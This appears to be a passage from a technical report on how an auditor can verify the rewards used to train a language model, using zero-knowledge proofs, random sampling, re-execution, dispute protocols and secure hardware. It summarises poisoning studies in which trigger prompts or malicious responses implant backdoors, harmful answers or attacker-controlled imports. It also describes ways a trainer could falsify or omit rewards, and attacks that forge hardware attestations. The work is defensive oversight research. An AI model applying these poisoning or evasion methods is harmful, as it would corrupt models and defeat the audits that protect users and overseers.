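To finish the proofs when training ends, the trainer needs enough processors to do all the proving in 198 hours. In the middle case, integer comparisons would need less than one RTX 4090, symbolic equality about 560 and short unit tests about 1,900. The mix of questions in DeepSeek's list would need about 580, slightly more than the 512 processors that trained the model. With only 100 RTX 4090s, the proofs would finish about 48 days after training started, while training takes eight days. That is acceptable if the auditor only has to sign off on the finished model, but too slow if the auditor wants to stop a run that is using false rewards.

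Waiting longer for proofs also reduces the total GPU time they take. Sun reports that OpenVM takes 2.4 seconds per block on 16 GPUs, compared with 5.0 seconds on four. The larger cluster is about twice as fast but uses 38 GPU-seconds per block instead of 20. The extra hardware may be worth it for Ethereum, which needs each proof within seconds. A trainer can wait longer, so it can give each batch to a few GPUs and keep them busy.

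Some proving steps are done once per batch. If the auditor wants one short proof instead of many pieces, the trainer has to join the pieces. Pi Squared found that shorter proofs took about 1.6 times as long to generate. Keeping the responses secret can take another step, because zkVMs' faster proofs are not always zero-knowledge. In *microLean and macroLean*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used SP1 to prove that small mathematical proofs were valid. This took 12 to 120 seconds without zero knowledge and 909 to 1,144 seconds with it.

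The extra time comes from a circuit that checks the first proof. This circuit has 27.6 million constraints, regardless of the size of the original computation. R1-Zero sampled its responses in 650 batches of 8,192. Making one zero-knowledge proof per batch would take about 207 machine-hours at the slowest of these times, so two machines could keep up with training. Making a separate proof for each of the 5.3 million responses would take well over a million machine-hours.

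### Making each check cheaper

The trainer can reduce C by declaring a checker that is easier to prove. For symbolic equality, the trainer can supply the algebraic steps as a hint. The trainer could then cause a right answer to be rejected by withholding those steps, so the rule can also require evidence for a reward of 0.

Suppose the reference answer is x² + 2x + 1. If the response is (x + 1)², the trainer supplies the steps that expand it. If the response is x² + 2x + 2, the trainer can supply x = 0, where the two expressions equal 1 and 2. Every reward needs either a derivation or a counterexample. The declared rule would be mathematical equality rather than SymPy's output, and it would need a fallback for cases where the trainer can find neither a derivation nor a counterexample.

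Checking that two polynomial expressions are equal doesn't require a derivation, because the guest can compare them at a random point in a large finite field, as in the sumcheck protocol. The auditor has to supply the point after the trainer has committed to the response. If such a check took a million cycles, proving it would take 0.25 GPU-seconds in the middle case instead of 75.

A similar shortcut works for unit tests when the reward is 1 only if every test passes. The trainer can then prove a reward of 0 by proving one failed test. If a quarter of the responses pass all ten tests, the average number of tests to prove falls from 10 per response to 3.25, and the middle estimate of proving time falls from 250 GPU-seconds to 81. This doesn't work for partial credit, because the reward then depends on how many tests passed.

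Programs that never finish take longer to prove, because the guest has to run them up to the instruction limit. With a limit of 15 billion cycles, one endless loop takes more than an hour of GPU time at the middle speed. If 1% of responses failed only in this way, they would add about 38 GPU-seconds to the average response. Lowering the limit to a billion cycles would cut that to 2.5 GPU-seconds, but some slow, correct programs would then fail. Blockchains have a similar problem when strangers choose what they must prove. Chaliasos, Swann and colleagues (2025) found in *Unaligned Incentives* that transactions designed to require a lot of proving work could delay final confirmation by a factor of about 94. Training doesn't directly reward a policy for writing programs that are slow to prove, but the policy may write them by accident.

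Compiled languages need fewer cycles than interpreted ones, because a Python interpreter uses dozens of machine instructions for an addition that a compiled program performs in one. But if the candidate has to run in an emulator to protect the test harness, the emulator's 35 cycles per instruction cancel most of the saving. The full saving is possible only if a zkVM can run the compiled program directly and keep it out of the harness's memory. Compiling just the test harness saves little, since running the candidate uses most of the cycles.

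Better compiler settings shorten the proving time for every check. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 programs on SP1 and RISC Zero. Standard optimisation cut proving time by a little over half compared with unoptimised code, but some techniques that speed up programs on ordinary processors slowed proving. For example, replacing a division with several simpler operations made one program 3.5 times as fast on an ordinary processor but 40% slower to prove on RISC Zero. An automatic search for better settings made some programs up to 2.2 times as fast as the standard settings did. That search would be worth doing once for a trainer that runs the same interpreter billions of times.

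Precompiles could speed up operations that a grader performs often, such as arithmetic on very large integers, but counting cycles may exaggerate the gain. In Succinct's signature example, a precompile cut cycles by a factor of 120. If each remaining cycle took 15 times as long to prove, as with the elliptic-curve operation in the SP1 measurements, proving would be only eight times as fast.

Each of these changes also adds code that might contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe how Google used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a type of encryption. The security firm Trail of Bits found bugs in the program being proved and used them to produce a valid proof of an even faster algorithm that it didn't have.

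### Checking formal proofs

A formal proof already contains the result of the search, so a checker only has to follow its steps. For tasks with formal statements, training could therefore reward difficult mathematics without running SymPy. This would also cover proof problems, which DeepSeek excluded from its mathematics data because the correctness of proofs is hard to determine.

Wang and colleagues describe an earlier Stanford project, zkPi, that built circuits by hand for checking Lean proofs. zkPi covers only part of Lean's logic, omitting, for example, quotient types, which Lean uses to treat different representations of the same object as equal. Wang and colleagues' own system, macroLean, avoids this limitation by running an existing Lean checker, written in Rust, inside SP1. They removed printing and parallel checking from the checker and moved parsing of the input file to the host.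 The guest publishes a hash of its input and an identifier for the theorem, so a prover cannot pass off a proof of one theorem as proof of another.

| Theorem | Ordinary Lean | macroLean, without zero knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Triple negation implies single negation | 1.2 ms | 11.9 s |
| n + 0 = 0 + n | 2.3 ms | 104.7 s |
| n + m = m + n | 2.6 ms | 120.3 s |

These theorems are tiny, but the time rises sharply from the first to the second. The exported proof also grows from 3 to 58 kilobytes, because the input must include the definitions and earlier theorems that a proof relies on. So much of the time probably goes on checking basic facts about numbers that the proofs for many responses would share. A trainer could check a shared library once and start each later check from the resulting memory state, as with a preloaded copy of SymPy.

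Wang and colleagues apparently didn't use graphics processors (GPUs). In Pi Squared's tests of SP1, four GPUs were about 40 times as fast as a 32-core processor on the larger inputs. A similar speedup would cut 120 seconds to about three seconds on four GPUs, or 12 GPU-seconds. But realistic proofs can take much longer to check. If an ordinary processor takes one second to check a proof, proving that check would take about 750 GPU-seconds at the middle speed, not counting the conversion of the policy's tactics into logical steps.

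Wang and colleagues also wrote a checker for a much simpler logic in Lurk, a programming language designed for zero-knowledge proofs. It proved the same three theorems in 3.4 to 67 seconds, with zero knowledge included. But it couldn't handle a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, and Lurk repeatedly crashed on complicated inputs, so the checker seems unsuitable for training even though it was faster on small examples.

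Metamath is easier to check than Lean because its proofs spell out every substitution. Pi Squared assembled 1,225 Metamath files and tested each of seven zkVMs on only some of them. Some files contain short lemmas from public Metamath databases, and others prove that a small program for transferring digital tokens ran correctly. The times below are for four RTX 4090s and January 2025 versions of the zkVMs. Size is the number of symbols in the file.

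| Size | SP1 | RISC Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0.69 s | 0.97 s |
| 6,249 | 0.74 s | 1.36 s |
| 21,332 | 1.19 s | 1.99 s |
| 73,862 | 3.47 s | 13.53 s |
| 258,135 | 10.15 s | 52.44 s |

SP1 takes about 36 millionths of a second for each extra symbol between the two largest files. At that rate, checking 5.3 million proofs of 6,249 symbols in large batches would take about 1,300 GPU-hours, or 1.3% of R1-Zero's training. Proving each one separately would take about 4,400 GPU-hours. This is the strongest measured case for checking a difficult answer with less compute.

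The policy would have to write in Metamath, though, and its proofs would be much longer than equivalent Lean proofs. A trainer that translated Lean proofs into Metamath outside the guest could replace a bad proof with a good one. Formal checking also works only for problems with formal statements, and most of DeepSeek's mathematics questions ask for a number or an expression.

Pi Squared proposes a system that turns an ordinary program's execution into a mathematical proof, then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that a small checker accepts it. This would remove the need to trust a separate compiler or interpreter for each language, but it wouldn't reduce the computation needed for unit tests. The largest file in the benchmark describes a single run of the token-transfer program, and proving it takes ten seconds on four processors, although a program that small should need very few instructions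 when run directly.

### How much faster must proving become?

A reasonable target is for the proofs to cost no more than 10% as much as the training. For R1-Zero, that is 0.38 cents per response, enough for about 32 seconds on an RTX 5090. The next table shows how many times faster or cheaper proving would have to become to meet this target without changing the checks.

| Check | Low | Middle | High |
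|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing an integer | Already met | Already met | Already met |
| Symbolic equality | Already met | 2.3 | 92 |
| Short unit tests | Already met | 7.7 | 1,500 |
| Repository test suite | 46 | 46,000 | 1.8 million |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of cycles per response, which varies between the low and high cases by a factor of 300 for symbolic equality, 1,000 for short unit tests and 2,000 for repository tests. The prover's speed varies by a factor of 20. The number of responses hardly affects the comparison, since training and proving both grow with it.

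The cycles are also the easiest input to measure. A zkVM can run a program and count its cycles without producing a proof, and these runs took Gassmann and colleagues about a second per program on average. A trainer could run its grader this way on a few thousand responses from an earlier run and replace the assumptions above with measured averages. The sample should include responses that crash or loop forever, because a small number of them can account for most of the proving work.

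The cost of proving has fallen quickly. The Ethereum Foundation reports a 45-fold drop in the cost of proving a block over nine months. BlockEden.xyz lists the zkVM Pico at 6.9 seconds per block on 64 RTX 5090s, or about 440 GPU-seconds. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* reports that 99.7% of the tested blocks took less than 12 seconds on 16 of these GPUs, or at most 192 GPU-seconds. OpenVM's preview needs 20. These are mostly developers' own figures for different blocks, and improvements aimed at Ethereum may help Python less.

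Short unit tests could meet the target without another improvement of that size. Proving only one failed test for each unsuccessful response reduces the middle case to 81 GPU-seconds, and a prover that actually handles 20 million cycles per second on ordinary code would reduce it to 16. Repository tests would need almost three more 45-fold improvements in the middle case. Even if each response took 100 times as much training compute as one of R1-Zero's, they would still need about a 460-fold reduction in proving compute and a zkVM that can run their build tools.

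## Can sampling, re-running or secure hardware replace a proof of every reward?

Sampling, re-running or secure hardware can often replace a proof of every reward. If the auditor is allowed to read the responses and the tests, they can re-run the checks on ordinary processors, which takes hundreds of times fewer hours than proving them. Otherwise, they can ask for proofs of a random sample, which catches widespread cheating but will usually miss false rewards if there are only a few. Secure hardware could cover every reward, even those from repository tests, but the auditor then has to trust the manufacturer and anyone who can open the machine. All of these methods also need a complete record of the rewards.

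### Checking a random sample

Suppose a fraction f of the recorded rewards is false. A random check lands on an honest reward with probability 1 − f, and k independent checks all do so with probability (1 − f)^k. The auditor therefore catches at least one false reward with probability

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues check 4,605 entries of each result in their design. The same number of checks on a run with a million rewards gives these probabilities:

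| False rewards | Share of the run | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | Near certainty |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.46% |

The chance that a given number of random checks catches a false reward depends on the share of rewards that are false, not on the size of the run. Relatively few checks are therefore enough when cheating is widespread, as when a provider skips most of the unit tests to save money. But if the trainer needs only a fixed number of false rewards, a longer run lowers their share and makes them harder to catch. To have a 99% chance of catching at least one of m false rewards among N, the auditor needs about 4.6 · N/m checks. For 200 false rewards among R1-Zero's 5.3 million, that is about 122,000 checks, or 2.3% of the run.

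Sampling makes most proofs practical. Proving 4,605 rewards from short unit tests would take about 320 GPU-hours and cost $134 by the middle estimates, compared with $155,000 for the whole run. Proving 4,605 scores from the 8B reward model would take 11 days on the machine that Liao and colleagues used. Repository tests would still be too expensive to prove, since even the sample would cost about $800,000, four times as much as R1-Zero's training.

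The auditor should check individual responses scattered across the run. If it checked nine whole steps of 512 responses, it would cover about as many rewards, but a trainer who had falsified every reward in 1% of the steps would escape detection 91% of the time. Proving scattered responses together is no harder, because the guest program can check each one's place in the log with a short Merkle path.

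A uniform sample also consists mostly of rewards that nobody has a reason to falsify. Suppose the trainer falsifies 800 of R1-Zero's rewards, all for computer security questions. Checking a uniform sample of 4,605 rewards would catch this only half the time. If the committed prompts carry topic labels and 8,000 responses concern security, checking 44 of those at random would catch it 99% of the time.

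### How few false rewards could change a model?

The right sample size depends on how many false rewards a trainer would need to steer the model, and there appears to be no published minimum for language models. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) proved exactly when an attacker who can alter rewards only by a limited amount can force a learner into a chosen behaviour in linear Markov decision processes, a simplified class of problems. Some of these problems are vulnerable, while in others the attacker must alter the rewards heavily, even if the learner uses a standard algorithm with no defences. The number of false rewards a trainer needs may therefore vary widely between tasks.

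The closest experiments with language models tampered with the prompts or responses but not the rewards. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) added 200 prompts with a hidden trigger to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 mathematics, science or programming problems. A 7B model trained on the altered mathematics set gave harmful answers to 67.1% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with 15.6% for the same model trained without the added prompts. The added prompts hardly changed the model's mathematics scores or its behaviour without the trigger.

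Guo and colleagues did not modify the grader, so a proof of every reward would have passed. Reading the prompts would work much better, because an auditor who opened 200 random prompts from the mathematics set would see about five of the added ones.

These figures also give a rough idea of how many false rewards a trainer would need for a similar effect. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt in each of five passes through the data, so the 200 prompts produced 8,000 responses. If the trainer needed 8,000 false rewards in a run as large as R1-Zero's, 4,605 checks would find at least one of them 99.9% of the time. If 200 were enough, the same checks would find one only 16% of the time.

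In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) changed the responses instead. They studied training in which several computers write responses, share them, and each calculate the rewards for themselves. In one experiment, a malicious computer supplied three of the 12 responses to each question, each with a correct answer and an irrelevant phrase. Within 40 rounds, the honest models wrote the phrase in almost all their responses. At 32 questions per round, this took about 3,840 malicious responses and no false rewards.

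The attack works because the update applies a response's advantage to every word in it. If a right answer with an odd phrase scores above its group's average, training makes both the phrase and the correct arithmetic more likely. In another experiment, more than half of the programs written by the honest models ended up importing a library that an attacker could control.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO with rule-based rewards as essentially robust to corrupted preference data, since it uses no preference labels. But the paper assumes that a trusted company runs the training, which an auditor checking that company can't assume.

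### Committing before the auditor draws

The sampling formula holds only if the trainer fixes every reward before learning which ones the auditor will check. The trainer therefore first publishes the Merkle root of its reward log. The auditor then announces random positions, and the trainer proves or opens the rewards there.

The auditor has to supply the random positions, as it does a judge's seeds. If the trainer derived them by hashing its own log, it could keep altering its commitments until the sample missed every false reward. With 0.1% of the rewards false, a sample of 4,605 misses them all 1% of the time, so the trainer would need only about 100 attempts. If only one reward were false, the first attempt would almost always work.

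The auditor can check rewards during training. It could check seven in each of R1-Zero's 650 batches of 8,192 responses, as long as it draws them after the trainer has committed to that batch. This catches false rewards at least as reliably as one large sample at the end, and it could stop a dishonest run early.

### Keeping the reward log complete

Random checks can't find a response that isn't in the log. Suppose two of eight responses to a question are right and earn a reward of 1, the other six earn 0, and only one of the right responses recommends Northwind. If the trainer leaves out the other right response, the average reward falls from 1/4 to 1/7. The Northwind response then scores 0.86 above the average instead of 0.75, so training makes recommending Northwind more likely, even though every reward in the log is correct.

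The trainer could also replace a wrong response with a second copy of the Northwind response, which would then count twice. Or it could keep re-scoring a response until it gets the reward it wants, which works if the checker is a judge with a random seed or a test whose result varies between runs.

To prevent this, the auditor can divide the log into numbered slots, one for each combination of step, question and response. R1-Zero's log would have about 5.3 million slots. Each slot has a fixed place in the Merkle tree and can hold only one entry. The auditor draws slot numbers, and an empty slot counts as a failed check. A trainer who leaves out 0.1% of the responses then has the same 99% chance of being caught as one who falsifies 0.1% of the rewards.

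Copies are harder to spot in a secret log, because each commitment contains its own random number, so two commitments to the same response look different. The auditor can solve this by supplying a random value for each batch after the policy's weights for that batch are fixed. That value and the slot number together determine the seed for sampling the response. Checking a slot then includes confirming that the committed policy produces the response from that seed, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose. A copied response would almost always fail this check, unless it was very short. The slot can determine the judge's seed in the same way.

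Proving where the responses came from requires a pass through the policy for each response. At the speed of Solberg's prover for a 32.5B model, checking 4,605 responses of 4,096 tokens would take about five days on one GPU. The policy would also have to generate its responses using the integer arithmetic that the prover supports.

Honest trainers also leave out responses. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that discarded every group whose responses all earned the same reward, because the policy learns nothing from such a group, and kept sampling until it had a full batch of useful groups. *Train What You Deploy* (2026), on training a coding model, describes removing faulty tasks before training. In one collection, 6.9% of tasks were invalid, including 5.9% that failed their own starting conditions.

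In such runs, the trainer must log everything it discards, with the reason. If it numbers the attempts in order and declares the rule that ends a batch, the auditor can check that the used and discarded groups add up to the total. The auditor should also sample the discards. If the trainer dropped a group because all 16 rewards were equal, the auditor can check those rewards like any others.

### Linking the log to the weights

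Even if the log is complete and correct, the training software could have used other numbers. For each step, the trainer should therefore commit to the weights before and after the update and to the part of the log that the update used. The auditor picks some steps at random, recalculates each response's advantage from the logged rewards, repeats the update and compares the resulting weights with the committed ones.

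Repeating updates takes much more computation than checking rewards, so the auditor would repeat only a small sample. If it repeated 100 steps, it would almost certainly catch a trainer who used other rewards in 10% of steps, but it would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing one who did so in 1% of steps. The chain must also start from the declared checkpoint, contain the declared number of steps and end at the released model. Otherwise the trainer could add a few steps of undeclared training at the end.

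Storing the weights for every step takes a lot of space, but *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) shows how to reduce it by recording only the weights that change. About 99% of the weights stay the same from one step to the next after rounding to the precision the model runs in. For a 7B model, this cuts the data from 14 GB to 140 MB per step, or from about 146 TB to 1.5 TB over 10,400 steps. The auditor can rebuild the rounded weights exactly, which is enough to check where a response came from. Repeating an update also requires the unrounded weights and the optimiser's internal values, so the trainer would have to save those occasionally and recompute the steps in between.

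### Running the checks again

A programmatic checker takes little computation to run without a proof. An auditor who receives the responses, tests and reference answers can confirm that they match the commitments, run the declared checker and compare its rewards with the reported ones. Re-running the checker gives the same assurance about those rewards as a zero-knowledge proof, and it works with existing containers, compilers and test frameworks.

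In the middle case for short unit tests, an ordinary processor core takes about a third of a second to test each response. Testing all 5.3 million R1-Zero responses would take about 490 core-hours, or under eight hours on a 64-core machine, plus the time to start the sandboxes. Proving those test runs would take 370,000 GPU-hours. For repository tests that take one minute each, running them would take 89,000 core-hours and proving the runs would take 2.2 billion GPU-hours.

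The main drawback is that the auditor sees the data, including any tests the trainer wants to keep secret. If the responses leaked, a competitor could train its own model on them. Checking only a sample limits how much the auditor sees, since 4,605 responses are less than 0.1% of the run. The trainer could also ask the auditor to work inside the trainer's building, on the auditor's own computer with no network connection.

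A rerun must also reproduce the original conditions. *Train What You Deploy* describes a procedure that makes this easier for repository tasks. The software extracts the model's changes to the project, applies them in a new sandbox made from the same image, and runs the tests there. It tries up to three methods of applying the changes until one works. An auditor would need the image, the changes and the order of the methods, but wouldn't have to repeat the model's whole working session.

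Unstable tests can hide false rewards. If 0.5% of honest rewards came out differently on a rerun, a sample of 4,605 rewards would contain about 23 mismatches, give or take five. A trainer who falsified 0.1% of the rewards would add about five more, which the auditor couldn't tell from chance variation. Rerunning each mismatch many times helps, because an unstable test will usually give the recorded reward eventually, while a stable test will never reproduce a false one. The trainer could still choose between the outcomes of unstable tests, so it is better to remove those tests before training.

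Re-running a reward model is quick too. At the earlier estimate of 0.02 seconds per score, an 8B model would score 4,605 responses in about a minute and a half. But the auditor would need the reward model's weights, and different hardware could give slightly different scores.

### Settling a disagreement

A court or regulator may have to decide who is right without the computers to repeat the work. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for this situation. A client gives the same job to two or more companies, and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement between them. The referee accepts the right result if at least one company is honest.

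Suppose two companies train a model for 8,000 steps from the same weights and data, and report different results. Each sends a referee hashes of its training state at 20 evenly spaced points. The referee finds the first hash on which they differ, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The companies repeat those steps and send 20 more hashes, which narrows it to 20 steps, and a third round narrows it to one.

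The companies then send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ. If the companies disagree about an input, the honest one can show where that input came from, for example with a Merkle path to the previous weights. If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee computes that operation itself. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

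With 20 hashes per round, each company has to repeat less than 6% of the training. For an 8B model, it also has to store a few hundred gigabytes of saved states.

Honest companies must get identical results, down to the last bit. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that performs additions in the same order on every type of graphics processor. With the library, training a 1B model took 67% longer on one type of A100, and fine-tuning an 8B model took 126% longer on another. The library supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single processor. Running everything twice at least doubles the total computation, but Arun and colleagues estimate that cryptographic proofs require at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original run.

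The same method suits program-checked rewards. Arun and colleagues cite earlier protocols, designed for ordinary processors, that narrow a dispute by repeatedly halving it. Reducing a dispute over a program that ran for 15 billion instructions to a single instruction would take 34 rounds. The companies could also stop at a stretch of about a million instructions, which one company would then prove in a zkVM. The proof would take a quarter of a second of GPU time at the middle proving speed, and the referee wouldn't need to see the program's data. This would work even for repository tests, if both companies could run them in an emulator that always executes the same instructions.

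The protocol fails if the companies agree on the same false result, because there is then no dispute to settle. The second company also sees all the data, so a trainer that wants to keep its responses secret is no better off than if it showed them to the auditor.

### What distributed training runs check

INTELLECT-2, a 32B model, is a useful test of these ideas because strangers volunteered much of its computing power. Their machines generated the responses and calculated the rewards, while the company Prime Intellect updated the weights on its own computers. Trusted validators checked a random part of each submission. If a submission failed the check, the system rejected it and expelled the machine that sent it.

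The validators used the TopLoc method to confirm that a response came from the right weights. Each volunteer's machine saved short fingerprints of the model's internal values while generating a response, which slowed it by about 1%. A validator then ran the finished response through the model in one pass and compared the values with the fingerprints. The checks usually took less than a minute. Volunteers couldn't pick easy questions, because a formula assigned each machine's questions based on its address, the step and the number of earlier submissions.

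The checks on the rewards were much weaker. Jaghouar and colleagues say validators confirmed that each reported reward was within a permitted range, but they do not list recalculating it among the checks. A volunteer could apparently have reported a 1 for a wrong answer. Recalculating the rewards would have taken much less computation than checking the weights, because the tasks were mathematics problems and short Python programs.

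Miahi and Belilovsky also tested their method in a live run over the public internet, in which validators checked that responses came from the right version of the policy.

Checking where responses come from stops only some of the attacks in *Hail to the Thief*. Blagoev and colleagues tested a rule that accepts a response only if each of its tokens is among the policy's 50 most likely choices at that point. This blocked the irrelevant phrase and the imported library. It did not block responses that claimed 2 + 2 = 5, because "5" was often among the 50 most likely tokens. It also did not stop an attacker who asked the real policy for 80 responses to each question and submitted the longest correct one. Fixing each response's seed would stop both, because the attacker could no longer choose what to submit.

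### Secure hardware

Secure hardware isolates a program from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. Intel and AMD sell server processors that can run a whole virtual machine this way and encrypt its memory. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) describes how researchers could use these processors to show that their code produced their results. The researchers would package the program, start it in a protected virtual machine and collect a signed report.

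The report contains a measurement, which is a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents. The report is signed with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The auditor builds an image from the declared grader and checks that its hash matches the measurement.

On its own, this signature shows only which program started on a genuine processor, not which response the program graded or what reward it gave. The grader could create a signing key when it starts, have the hardware include a hash of the key in its report, and sign every reward together with the slot number and the hashes of the prompt and the response. The auditor would check one hardware report and millions of ordinary signatures.

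A protected virtual machine can run a normal operating system, so it can handle the compilers, containers and test suites that zkVMs can't. But the candidate program, which the policy writes, must not have access to the signing key, or it could sign its own rewards. Running each candidate in a separate virtual machine would prevent this. Secure hardware also doesn't stop the trainer from slowing a machine down or repeating an unstable test, so the auditor still needs instruction limits and a complete log.

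A reward model could run on protected graphics processors, which would keep its weights secret and avoid spending up to 206 seconds proving each score. No one appears to have published measurements of how much secure hardware slows down a grader, a test sandbox or a reward model. The program runs directly on the processor, and most of the extra work is encrypting memory and moving data in and out. The slowdown should therefore be far smaller than a zkVM's, but a trainer would have to measure it, especially for tests that start thousands of short-lived sandboxes.

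The auditor must also trust the manufacturer, which designs the chip and certifies its keys. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see this as a serious problem for international agreements, because only a few companies make such hardware and a country may not want to rely on another country's supplier. They estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

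### Attacks on secure hardware

Researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in 2025. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both place a small device between the machine's memory modules and their slots, and use it to extract secrets from protected programs. Both exploit the way current processors encrypt memory, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Fixing this requires changes to the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, cites both attacks as papers at a leading security conference in 2026.

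*TEE Anchor* points out that these attacks require physical access, so machines in a guarded data centre are safer. This reassures a customer who rents a machine from a cloud provider and worries about other customers, but it reassures an auditor much less because a large trainer may own the data centre and employ the guards. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that the security model for such hardware should include physical attacks. Until it does, the auditor should require the grader to run on machines the trainer can't open, such as the auditor's own or an independent cloud provider's.

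Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that uses only software to extract a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors. The processor uses this secret to derive the keys that sign its reports. A trainer with such a key could sign a report for a grader that never ran, and the auditor couldn't tell it from a real one.

A trainer who uses secure hardware should therefore keep the committed responses, so that the auditor can recompute the rewards for a random sample or ask for proofs of them. If the trainer had forged 0.1% of the signed rewards, 4,605 random checks would find at least one forgery 99% of the time, however the hardware had failed.

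For R1-Zero's 5.3 million responses, with ten short unit tests each, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Cost | What the auditor sees | Whom or what one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of every reward | 370,000 GPU-hours, about $155,000 | Commitments and rewards | The proof system and its software |
| Proof of 4,605 random rewards | 320 GPU-hours, about $134 | Commitments and rewards | The proof system, and the auditor's random draw; rare false rewards usually escape |
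| Re-execution | 490 core-hours for the whole run, or 26 core-minutes for 4,605 responses | The responses and tests it reruns | The auditor, to keep the data secret and report honestly; in a dispute protocol, at least one of the companies |
| Secure hardware | Ordinary running time plus an unmeasured slowdown | Signed rewards and the grader's measurement | The manufacturer, and anyone with physical access to the machine |
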